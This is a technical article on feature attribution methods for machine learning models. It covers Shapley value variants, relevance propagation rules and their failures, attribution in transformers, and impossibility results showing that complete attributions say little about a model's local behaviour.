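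In their other experiment, Chen and colleagues wanted to learn about the world instead of the model. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, and fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. Conditional values spread credit over correlated genes, which helps here because the Lasso may have kept the wrong one. However, interventional values did about as well with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the matrices for the conditional values took six hours.

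The gene experiment supports spreading credit, but not necessarily doing it in the attribution. The interventional shares better fit the definition of faithfulness given at the start, which concerns how the output responds to changes in the input. Changing $x_2$ alone does not change $f$, and only $(1, 0)$ agrees with that. The conditional shares describe what one can infer about the output from knowing a feature, which can be what an auditor wants. If a lender removes a protected characteristic from a model and the characteristic still receives a large conditional share, the remaining features may be acting as proxies for it. The applicant's notice of reasons should not list the characteristic as something the formula used.

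In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) are less willing to let the application decide between conditional and interventional values, because each has a serious problem. Conditional values require a further model of how the features relate, and interventional values query the model outside its training data. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) defends such queries, arguing that impossible inputs, such as teenage grandmothers, needn't matter to someone who only wants to map the model's decision boundary. It also reserves the term "interventional" for a third value function, which uses a causal ordering of the real features to work out how changing one would alter the others, so a report of "interventional" Shapley values can mean two different things.

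## Can relevance be conserved at every layer and still reach irrelevant inputs?

In layer-wise relevance propagation, conservation fixes how much relevance a neuron passes back, and the local rule determines how that relevance is divided among the neuron's inputs. The rule plays the same role as the path in integrated gradients and the value function in Shapley values. How relevance is divided depends on the network's internal connections, so it can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

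For the loan formula $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(3, 1)$, the z+ rule gave $(1, 0)$ with one way of writing the network and $(0, 1)$ with the other. The rule therefore violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. One could defend giving credit to either feature, since both matter to the minimum, but it is harder to defend giving credit to a dummy feature, which does not affect the output.

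The z+ rule can do that too. Take a network with three hidden neurons, two of which are identical:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 297\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 297\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

The last two terms cancel, so $x_2$ has no effect on the output, which is 3 at $(3, 1)$. The table shows how five rules divide this output. The γ rule multiplies every positive weight by $1 + \gamma$ and then divides relevance as the z rule does. It is the same as the z rule at $\gamma = 0$ and approaches the z+ rule as $\gamma$ grows.

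| Rule | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| γ, with $\gamma = 0.01$ | 1.515 | 1.485 | 3 |
| γ, with $\gamma = 0.25$ | 0.144 | 2.856 | 3 |
| αβ, with $\alpha = 2$ | 0.06 | 2.94 | 3 |
| z+ | 0.03 | 2.97 | 3 |

All five rules conserve relevance at every layer. The z rule sends 297 to one twin neuron and −297 to the other, and these cancel at $x_2$. The z+ rule sends nothing to the neuron with the negative weight, so nothing cancels the relevance that reaches $x_2$ through its twin. The αβ rule sends that neuron negative relevance, but far too little to cancel the relevance from its twin.

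### Images that cannot affect the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, built a benchmark from the same idea. An earlier test arranged four images of different classes in a two-by-two grid and checked whether the attribution for a class fell on the matching image. That test can penalize correct attributions because the network receives the whole grid as input. If two of the images show similar dogs, one dog may raise the score of the other's class, and an attribution that highlights both would be right.

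Rao and colleagues therefore pass each of the four images through the convolutional layers separately and give it its own classification head, with zero weights to the other three images, so that those images cannot influence the class score. Replacing an image with a black patch would give a weaker guarantee, because the network could still respond to the patch's shape or position. They also put two images of the same class in opposite corners to detect methods that highlight everything resembling the class, whether or not it is connected to the head.

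The score is the fraction of the positive attribution that falls on the connected image. It is 1 if all of it falls there and 0.25 if the attribution is spread evenly over the grid. For each method, Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 attributions on ImageNet classifiers, including VGG19 and ResNet152.

| Methods | Result with disconnected images | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, relevance propagation | Near-perfect | No signal flows back through zero weights |
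| Occlusion of patches | Good | Covering a disconnected image changes nothing |
| Grad-CAM and most of its relatives | Worse | They average gradients over the grid, so both images of the repeated class light up |
| RISE, which covers random parts of the image | Poor | Pixels that share a mask with important ones get the same credit |

Relevance propagation passes this test, but its success depends on how the network is written. Rao and colleagues insert one more linear layer before the classification head. Most of its neurons copy the activations of the connected image. Two extra neurons sum the activations of the disconnected images, one with a positive sign and the other with a negative sign, and their contributions cancel in the next layer. The network still computes the same function. But the z+ rule discards the negative contribution and sends most of the relevance to the positive neuron,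 which can only pass it on to the disconnected images. In their VGG19 example, almost all of the attribution moves to the disconnected images.

Nobody would design a classifier this way, so the construction doesn't show how often the fault occurs in practice. But relevance commonly depends, to a milder degree, on how a network is written. Many image networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales activations between layers. Before propagating relevance, one can merge it into a neighbouring layer, as Rao and colleagues do, or replace it with a separate convolution. Both versions compute the same function, but the relevance can differ. Agreeing on one standard form makes results comparable, but it doesn't show that the form gives the right shares.

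They also caution that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for a good method, because the test does not check how the attribution is distributed within the connected image.

### Why later layers lose their influence

Applying the z+ rule through many layers creates a different problem. For each layer, the rule can be written as a matrix $Z_l^+$ whose entries are the nonnegative fractions of its relevance that each neuron sends back. The final map is the product of these matrices, applied to a vector that holds the score of the class being explained.

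Suppose every layer has two neurons. Each sends 60% of its relevance to one neuron in the layer below and 40% to the other, and the two send their larger shares to different neurons. The explanation for class A starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, and the explanation for class B starts with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
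| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |
| 5 | (0.5002, 0.4998) | (0.4998, 0.5002) |

The total relevance is 1 at every layer. But after five layers, the explanations for two different classes are practically the same, because each step averages away most of the difference between them.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove a general version. Let $A_1, A_2, A_3, \ldots$ be non-negative matrices that approach a limit. If the limit has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns, the product approaches a matrix of rank one:

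$$A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots = c\,u^\top.$$

Multiplying a matrix of the form $cu^\top$ by any vector $v$ gives $c$ times the number $u^\top v$, so the map is always a multiple of $c$, whatever the later layers send back. The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Each further multiplication produces non-negative mixtures of those columns, so the cone narrows until only one direction is left.

Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they have no nonzero entry in common, so the two neurons send their relevance to entirely different neurons below. Their relevance then never mixes, and the difference between them can remain. Fully connected layers meet the condition on the columns. In a convolutional layer with 1×1 kernels, relevance stays at its location in the image, so the maps converge separately at each location. Larger kernels overlap and mix relevance from neighbouring locations, but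 more slowly than a fully connected layer does.

The theorem concerns infinite matrix products, and real networks have at most a few dozen layers, so it establishes only a tendency. In simulations by Sixt and colleagues, the products converge exponentially fast. The matrices also contain the activations for the particular image, so maps still differ between images. But the influence of the later layers, which choose between the classes, fades.

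Completeness still holds because each map sums to its own class score. If one class scores 10 and another 5, a fully converged rule produces the same map for both, except that every value is twice as large for the first. That difference disappears when software rescales the maps for display.

Sixt and colleagues then measured the effect on 200 images for each of three networks. They looked at a small network and two standard ones, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, in three ways:

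- They explained the correct class and a random class and compared the maps with a similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. The methods that converge scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8.
- Following a test by Adebayo and colleagues, they replaced the network's parameters with random ones, starting from the last layer. The maps of the converging methods hardly changed, even after some of the convolutional layers were random too.
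- They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors and measured the angle between the results further down. For almost all the modified propagation rules, the cosine of the angle reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. For the z+ rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in the small network, which has six layers.

VGG-16's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable on one photograph. Sixt and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the problem because most images in the standard datasets show a single object, so nobody needed to explain a second one.

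PatternAttribution also failed, although it was the only method that withstood the shifted inputs in the tests by Kindermans and colleagues. Sixt and colleagues have no proof of convergence for PatternAttribution and rely on measurements. Integrated gradients uses the ordinary gradient and Shapley values use only the model's outputs, so neither is affected.

Negative entries can prevent the collapse. If each neuron sends 1.5 times its relevance to one neuron and −0.5 times to the other, the total is still conserved, but $(1, 0)$ becomes $(1.5, -0.5)$, then $(2.5, -1.5)$, then $(4.5, -3.5)$. The difference between two classes doubles with every layer. This may also explain why rules that keep negative relevance often produce noisy maps, with large positive and negative values that cancel in the sum. Some negative relevance is not always enough to prevent the collapse. In the experiments, the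 αβ rule still converged with $\alpha = 2$, and a much larger $\alpha$ stopped the convergence but added noise.

Of the modified rules, only DeepLIFT and the z rule, which amounts to gradient × input, passed the tests. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but a negative weight turns one into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged as well.

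### Composite rules

The usual remedy is to apply different rules to different parts of the network, typically the z or epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the z+ or αβ rule in the convolutional layers. This restores some sensitivity to the class. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the parameters of VGG-16, the maps from such a composite changed, but mostly in which regions were brighter. The fully connected layers can move relevance from one region to another, but the convolutional layers then fill in each region's details in nearly the same way for every class. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the composite did not solve the problem.

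This fits what Rao and colleagues found with the ordinary grids, where all parts of the network stay connected. Their main configuration is a composite of this kind, and it located the right image better than any other method. When they varied $\gamma$ in the convolutional layers, localization was poor with values up to 0.01, especially at the input, and good with values of 0.1 or more. Their explanation is that ignoring negative contributions preserves the signs that the last layers assign, so the map at the input largely keeps the location found at the end. The test measures only which of the four images receives the relevance, so such a map can score well even though the details inside the chosen image ignore much of the network's computation.

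Others subtract the map of the competing classes from the map of the class of interest. The resulting map depends on the class, but Sixt and colleagues point out that the underlying convergence remains.

### Maps that ignore the class and pass occlusion tests

If such maps hardly depend on the last layers, their good performance in occlusion tests is surprising. These tests remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure how much the prediction changes. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) propose an explanation for both results in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*.

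The z+ rule and several similar ones discard terms that point away from the current activations, leaving roughly a sum of the weights of active neurons. In a network with one hidden layer and random weights, a neuron is active only if its weight vector points to the same side as the input. With many neurons whose weights have no preferred direction, everything except the direction of the input averages out, so the map is approximately the input image itself. Under further conditions, alignment in one layer improves alignment in the layer below. Randomising the weights therefore leaves the map recognisable. In a trained network the alignment is weaker, and the map tends to keep the edges of the main object and lose the background.

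The same account explains the results of the occlusion tests. A pixel gets a high score if it feeds many active neurons, and removing such pixels disrupts the prediction. The same pixels can have this effect for every class, so a map can pass the test and still show little about why the network chose a cat over a dog.

Zheng and colleagues also tested their account against the rank-one theorem, which they take to imply that no change to the top layers can alter the map. They deleted most of the weights rather than randomising them, for example keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer. The maps then lost much of their content. This result supports their account but doesn't refute the theorem, because Sixt and colleagues expect convergence in convolutional layers to be partly local, so relevance that starts from a few locations may never spread to the rest of the image.

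The alignment account is weakest in its treatment of the denominators in the z+ rule, which ensure that relevance is conserved. Zheng and colleagues leave them out because maps are normalised before display. But the denominators differ from neuron to neuron, so they affect the relative shares of relevance as well as the overall scale.

### Attention and normalisation

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain two components for which the older rules were not designed. A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, with a vector $x_i$ for each. An attention head computes weighted averages of these vectors,

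$$y_j = \sum_i x_i\, p_{ij},$$

where a softmax turns scores $q_{ij}$ for how well two tokens match into weights $p_{ij}$ that sum to 1. A token can therefore affect the result in two ways, through its own vector and through the weights.

Gradient × input, which conserves relevance in a ReLU network without biases, counts both ways in full. For a simple product $y = ab$, it gives $ab$ to each factor and so $2ab$ in total. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derive the corresponding error for an attention head. If the scores and vectors have a mean of zero under the attention weights, then

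$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j},$$

where $x'_j$ are the vectors that do the querying. The last term is the surplus or shortfall. It depends on the covariance between the scores and the vectors, which is unlikely to be zero because the network computes the scores from the vectors.

The other component is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by $\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$, with a small constant $\varepsilon$. Here Ali and colleagues show that

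$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]} \sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, only about a hundred-thousandth of the relevance gets through LayerNorm, because doubling all its inputs hardly changes its output, so the gradient in that direction is almost zero.

Ali and colleagues fix both components by treating the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominator as constants when they compute the explanation. Both components are then linear, so the z rule conserves relevance in them. In code, this only requires blocking the gradient at those two places before computing gradient × input. The resulting sums match the output much more closely, though not exactly, and Ali and colleagues suspect that biases in the linear layers cause the remaining difference. The activation functions between the linear layers may also contribute, since *A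 Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that these early implementations applied relevance propagation only inside the attention blocks.

The repair also improved the ranking of the inputs. Ali and colleagues tested this by adding tokens or graph nodes to an empty input in order of relevance and measuring the area under the curve of the correct class's probability.

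| Propagation | Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Digits as graphs (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.942 |
| Attention repaired | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.942 |
| LayerNorm repaired | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.947 |
| Both repaired | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.948 |

Using both repairs worked best on all nine datasets, and most of the gain came from the LayerNorm repair. On the digits, gradient × input severely violated completeness, with sums that were almost anticorrelated with the output, yet its ranking was nearly as good as the repaired method's.

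Conservation can also hold while a relevant input receives no relevance. Holding the attention weights constant can cause this, because it gives no relevance to whatever set them. Suppose a head reads one of two tokens, with values 5 and 1, and a third token determines which. If the head reads the first token, the output is 5 and that token receives all the relevance. The third token receives none, although changing it could lower the output to 1.

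*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi et al., 2024) propagates relevance through the attention weights as well. Whenever the network multiplies an attention weight by a value, each factor gets half of the relevance. The weight's half passes back through the softmax to the vectors that produced the attention scores. The paper reports more faithful attributions than existing methods on several language models, including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b, and on vision transformers.

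The equal split conserves relevance by construction. The softmax step is less clear. For scores $Z_i$ with weights $A_i$, the rule is

$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i\Big(R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_k R_{A_k}\Big),$$

as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, restate it. If all the scores are equal, the right-hand sides add up to zero, however much relevance arrives. The rule comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, so the step conserves relevance only if one also counts the expansion's constant term as a recipient.

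### Comparison with leave-one-out effects

The equal split makes the attributions depend again on how the network is written. You et al. use the function $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, where the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, the first split gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to $x_1 x_2$, and the second gives 6 each to $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the shares are $(6, 6, 12)$. If it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, the shares are $(12, 6, 6)$. Both sets of shares add up to 24, and every feature has a leave-one-out effect of 24 under either ordering.

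You et al. then trained a small attention network without softmax on handwritten digits. Without the softmax, multiplying the network's three matrices in either order gives the same output. The AttnLRP attributions for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79, and their correlations with the leave-one-out effects were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical attributions for both orders, but their correlation with the leave-one-out effects was −0.37, so attributions can evidently be the same for both networks and still be wrong.

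Finally, they compared the methods on BERT, a standard language model, trained to classify the sentiment of short (SST) and long (IMDB) film reviews. The first two columns below give the correlation between each token's attribution and the effect of removing that token alone. The other two measure how much better the output holds up when removing the least relevant tokens first than when removing the most relevant first, so higher is better.

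| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal, SST | Removal, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights held constant, as in Ali and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out effects | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On the short reviews, the method that treats the attention weights as constant agrees much better with the leave-one-out effects. You et al. attribute this mainly to the softmax rule, which relies on the slope at the current scores. That slope can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a token. Switching to constant weights helped most in the middle and later layers. However, the constant-weights method avoids both the softmax rule and the equal split, so the comparison can't fully separate the two causes.

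The removal scores give a different ranking. AttnLRP is slightly ahead on the short reviews and behind on the long ones. On the long reviews, both propagation methods do far better than the leave-one-out effects themselves. A long review usually contains several words that express the same opinion, and leave-one-out effects can miss all of them, as they did with the two saturated features.

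## What can a user not infer from a complete attribution?

An applicant who sees a positive share for income will probably conclude that earning a little more would raise the score. Someone who sees a share of zero for the watermark on an X-ray will probably conclude that the model ignores it. Both conclusions are about the model's behaviour near the input, but a complete attribution accounts for the difference between the output at the input and the output at a baseline, which may be far away. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2024) proves that conclusions like these can be no better than random guesses unless the user knows more about the model. The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and a mild form of linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP.

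### The mechanism with one feature

If a model has only one feature, completeness determines that feature's attribution, $a = f(x) - f(x')$. For each of the five models below, the baseline is $x' = 0$ and the input is $x = 1$.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(4x,\; 3 - 2x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| $\min(2x,\; 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
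| $\max(2x - 1,\; 1 - 2x)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $\max(x,\; 5 - 10x)$ | 5 | 1 | −4 | 1 |

The second model is a tent that rises to 2 at $x = 0.5$ and falls back to 1 at $x = 1$. It has the same attribution as the first model, but raising $x$ to 1.1 increases the first model's output to 1.1 and lowers the tent's to 0.8. The third model also has the same attribution, but its output doesn't change at all. The fourth model's attribution is zero, although its output is changing quickly. The last model has the same output as the first at every point from $x = 0.5$ upwards, but its attribution is −4 instead of 1.

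Each attribution correctly describes the change from the baseline. There are no interactions to divide, so the difficulties in the study room example don't arise. But the attribution contains no information about the slope at the input, because the function can take any path between its values at the baseline and the input. Averaging over a distribution of baselines doesn't help, because changing the function away from the input can give the average output any value.

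### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a statement about hypothesis tests. The user picks a feature $j$ and a radius $\delta$, and asks how the output behaves while that feature varies between $x_j - \delta$ and $x_j + \delta$. They study two tasks:

- In recourse, a person wants to know how to change a decision, so the user has to tell whether the output increases or decreases with the feature.
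- In the search for spurious features, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant near the input, and the alternative is that it varies noticeably.

A test looks only at the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability between 0 and 1. Its specificity is the probability of not rejecting a true null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting a false one. Both refer to the worst case among the models that fit the hypothesis. A perfect test scores 1 on both. Tossing a biased coin that rejects with probability $p$ gives a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$. According to the theorem, no test based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee more than the coin:

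$$\text{Specificity} \le 1 - \text{Sensitivity}.$$

The one-feature models show why. Let the null hypothesis be that the output decreases near $x = 1$, and suppose that a test rejects it 70% of the time when the attribution is 1. Both models have this attribution, so the test rejects at the same rate for both. Rejecting is correct for $f(x) = x$, so the sensitivity is at most 0.7, but it is a mistake for the tent, so the specificity is at most 0.3. The two bounds add up to 1 for any rejection rate.

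In an additive model, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \cdots + f_n(x_n)$, the other features' attributions do not help the user tell whether $f_j$ is straight or tent-shaped. This follows from linearity, which Bilodeau and colleagues need only for such models. Linearity gives feature $j$ the attribution it would receive if $f_j$ were the entire model, and completeness sets that attribution to $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X'_j)]$. Replacing a straight $f_j$ with a tent that has the same difference therefore changes how the model responds to feature $j$ but leaves the entire attribution vector unchanged.

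This condition is weaker than ordinary linearity in that it doesn't restrict how a method divides interactions, but it also prevents a feature from receiving credit for another feature's term, which ordinary linearity allows. For example, dividing the output difference equally among all features is complete and linear in the ordinary sense but violates the condition. The theorem therefore doesn't cover equal shares, although nobody would expect them to be more informative.

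Two further assumptions allow the function to behave differently outside the range the user asks about. First, the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent. Second, part of the baseline lies outside that range, as it does in the example for any $\delta$ below 1. If the range extended to the baseline, a function that increased throughout the range would have a positive attribution, and the sign would answer the recourse question.

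### From the worst case to trained networks

A worst case may be rare. A simple random model gives an idea of how often the sign of an attribution would mislead. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and let the function have slope $s$ within a distance $\delta$ of the input and slope $t$ on the rest of the way. The attribution is $\delta s + (1 - \delta)t$. If $s$ and $t$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance, the attribution and the local slope have opposite signs with probability

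$$\frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\frac{1 - \delta}{\delta}.$$

| Radius $\delta$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wrong sign | 25% | 42% | 46% | 48% |

The smaller the neighbourhood is relative to the distance to the baseline, the less it contributes to the attribution, and the closer the attribution's sign comes to matching the local slope's sign only by chance. Errors would be less frequent if the slopes inside and outside the neighbourhood tended to have the same sign. The average error rate therefore depends on how similarly the particular model behaves in different places.

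Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data. They computed SHAP values and integrated gradients for various features and compared them with what the networks did near the input, for both recourse and spurious features. A test needs a cut-off, such as rejecting the null hypothesis whenever the attribution exceeds 0.1. Each cut-off gives one pair of sensitivity and specificity values, and plotting all the pairs gives an ROC curve, where random guessing falls on the diagonal.

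Tests using either method did no better than random guessing. The examples included recourse on a wine-quality dataset and spurious features on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. A test's accuracy can look better than this because one answer may be right much more often than the other. If a network's output increases with the feature in 80% of cases, always answering "increasing" is right 80% of the time without looking at any attribution. The comparison with random guessing allows for this imbalance.

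These networks learned from real data and nobody built them to mislead a test, so the result is not confined to contrived functions. It is also compatible with the success of interventional Shapley values in the loan experiment by Chen and colleagues, because their model was linear in the log odds, while Bilodeau and colleagues study changes near the input in networks that can be nonlinear between the input and the baseline.

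Their theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, none of which is complete. The gradient gives the last column of the table of models exactly, but describes only very small changes. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over randomly perturbed copies of the input, and LIME fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs for perturbed inputs, so both can describe a neighbourhood of a chosen size. For the tent at $x = 1$, both return −2 as long as the perturbations are smaller than 0.5. Larger perturbations mix in the slope from the other side of the peak.

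### Asking the model directly

A user who wants to know how the output responds to small changes in a feature can instead make those changes and observe the output. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once a user has defined a concrete task, repeated evaluations of the model can outperform more complex attribution methods.

For spurious features, one can draw random values of the feature near $x_j$, run the model on each, and reject the null hypothesis if any output differs. A constant model never triggers a rejection, so the specificity is 1. To find changes reliably, we need a limit on how abruptly the model can respond, since otherwise a change could hide between the sampled points. Let $L$ be the largest possible change in output per unit change in the input, and $\varepsilon$ the size of change that matters. With $n$ evaluations, Bilodeau and colleagues obtain

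$$\text{Sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

If the fraction is 0.02, 114 evaluations are enough for a sensitivity of 90%, but if it is 0.0001, the same sensitivity takes about 23,000. The direct test needs more evaluations when the relevant change is small compared with what the model could do, and it needs a new set for each feature, whereas integrated gradients gives the shares of all features at once. But the user can bring the direct test as close to certainty as they like by running more evaluations, while no amount of computation can turn those shares into an answer about the neighbourhood.

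The limit $L$ is an assumption about the model. Stronger assumptions can make complete attributions informative too. In a linear model, dividing a feature's share by the feature's change from its baseline value gives the slope. If the user knows that the output never changes direction as the feature increases, a nonzero difference from a single baseline shows whether the output rises or falls. The impossibility result applies to users who have no such knowledge.

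Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, find that other kinds of explanation also require such knowledge. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. By this standard, SHAP is not informative when the model could be any decision tree, and the gradient is not informative when it could be any differentiable function. For instance, $f(x) = x - 100(x - 1)^2$ has a slope of 1 at $x = 1$, like $f(x) = x$, but increasing $x$ to 1.1 lowers its output from 1 to 0.1. If we know that the slope changes by at most 5 per unit, a slope of 1 at $x = 1$ guarantees that the output rises at least until $x = 1.2$. Günther and colleagues derive their own conditions under which the various methods become informative. So giving up completeness doesn't by itself make an explanation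 a reliable guide to the model.

### Zero shares on every example

Practitioners often drop features whose absolute SHAP values have a small average over a dataset. This can remove a feature the function depends on, even though the average covers many predictions. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the data lie on a ring. One feature has an interventional SHAP value of zero at every point of the ring, although the function depends on it there. The paper uses a linear program to choose the function's values away from the ring.

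Four points are enough to see how this works. Let the data be $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, all equally likely, and let the model be

$$f = x_1(1 - 4x_2^2).$$

At each of the four points, the output is simply $x_1$. For the input $(1, 0)$, the interventional value function gives the following.

| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| $x_1$ | −1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 |
| both | 1 |

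The −1 arises because the method includes $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which never occur in the data. When only $x_1 = 1$ is known, the method draws $x_2$ from the data without regard to $x_1$. Half of the draws are 0, where the output is 1, and the other half are 1 or −1, where the output is −3. The feature $x_1$ therefore contributes −1 when it is added first and +1 when it is added second, which averages to 0, so the method assigns the entire output to $x_2$. The share of $x_1$ is also zero at the other three points, so its average over the data is zero. A practitioner who dropped $x_1$ for this reason would lose the feature that determines the output on the data.

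### Shares for features that could not have mattered

A second line of criticism comes from logic-based explanation, which identifies the features that guarantee a prediction. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. Unlike a dummy feature, an irrelevant feature may be relevant for other inputs.

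*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a small example with two yes-or-no features. It could describe a bank that offers product 1 to everyone who owns a home ($x_1 = 1$). Everyone else gets product 2 if they have savings ($x_2 = 1$) and product 0 if they don't. A homeowner with savings gets product 1, and the baseline is a person with neither.

| Present features | Product |
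|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| home | 1 |
| savings | 2 |
| both | 1 |

Owning a home guarantees product 1, so it forms an abductive explanation by itself. No abductive explanation contains savings, so savings are irrelevant to this prediction. Yet the home's Shapley value is 0, because it contributes +1 when added first and −1 when added second. Savings contribute 2 when added first and 0 when added second, so their Shapley value is 1. The two values sum to 1, which matches the change in output, even though the only relevant feature receives no credit.

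Removing the savings changes nothing and removing the home changes the product, so the leave-one-out effects agree with the logical result. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent the mistake either, because savings matter for people without a home, and the Shapley value counts the order in which savings are added before the home.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found several kinds of mismatch between a feature's share and its relevance. An irrelevant feature can have a nonzero share, or even a larger share than a relevant feature, and a relevant feature can have a share of zero. In a decision tree from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute share. Such cases are easy to produce. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) expresses the mismatch as a set of constraints on a classifier's outputs,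 and any solution gives a classifier whose only relevant feature has a share of zero and whose irrelevant features have nonzero shares.

These papers use the average output over all possible inputs as the value function, rather than a single baseline. The bank example shows the problem in that form if we change the outputs for people without a home from 0 and 2 to −0.5 and 1.5. The average output is then 0.75, and the shares are 0 for the home and 0.25 for savings.

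Part of the problem comes from treating product numbers as quantities. If the bank renames product 2 as product 5, the shares under the original baseline become −1.5 for the home and 2.5 for savings, although no customer gets a different product. The objection is strongest for such labels. If the outputs were credit limits in thousands, their sizes would be meaningful, and 1 would be a fair average of how much savings add to the limit with and without a home. That average would still mislead this customer, whose savings made no difference to the limit.

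But the numbering of classes can't be the whole explanation, because *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the mismatch also occurs in functions that output only 0 or 1. For every even number of features from four up, there is such a function with an input where an irrelevant feature has a nonzero share and a relevant feature has a share of zero. The paper's constructions use a feature that switches between two copies of a function. In the smallest version, the output is $x_1$ if $x_3 = 0$ and $x_2$ if $x_3 = 1$. At $(1, 1, 1)$, with all eight inputs equally likely, the shares of $x_1$, $x_2$ and the switch $x_3$ are 1/8, 3/8 and 0. These sum to 1/2, which is the output of 1 minus the average output of 1/2.

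In this case, though, the zero is partly justified, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal and flipping the switch alone leaves the output at 1. The switch counts as relevant because it and $x_2$ together guarantee the output. Relevance thus concerns another kind of change, in which some features stay fixed and all the others may take any value.

### Corrected value functions

Létoffé and colleagues don't blame the Shapley value itself. They keep the formula and replace the value function. First, they define a function $\sigma$ that is 1 when a new input gives the same prediction as the original one and 0 when it doesn't. For a numerical output, "the same" means within a chosen tolerance. With all possible inputs equally likely, two of their value functions are

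$$v_s(S) = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v_s(S) = 1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$v_s$ is the probability that the prediction stays the same when only the features in $S$ are held fixed. $v_a$ is 1 only if the prediction is certain to stay the same, which means $S$ is sufficient. Renaming the classes doesn't change either value. For the bank, $v_s$ gives 1/2 to the home and 0 to savings, while $v_a$ gives 1 to the home and 0 to savings.

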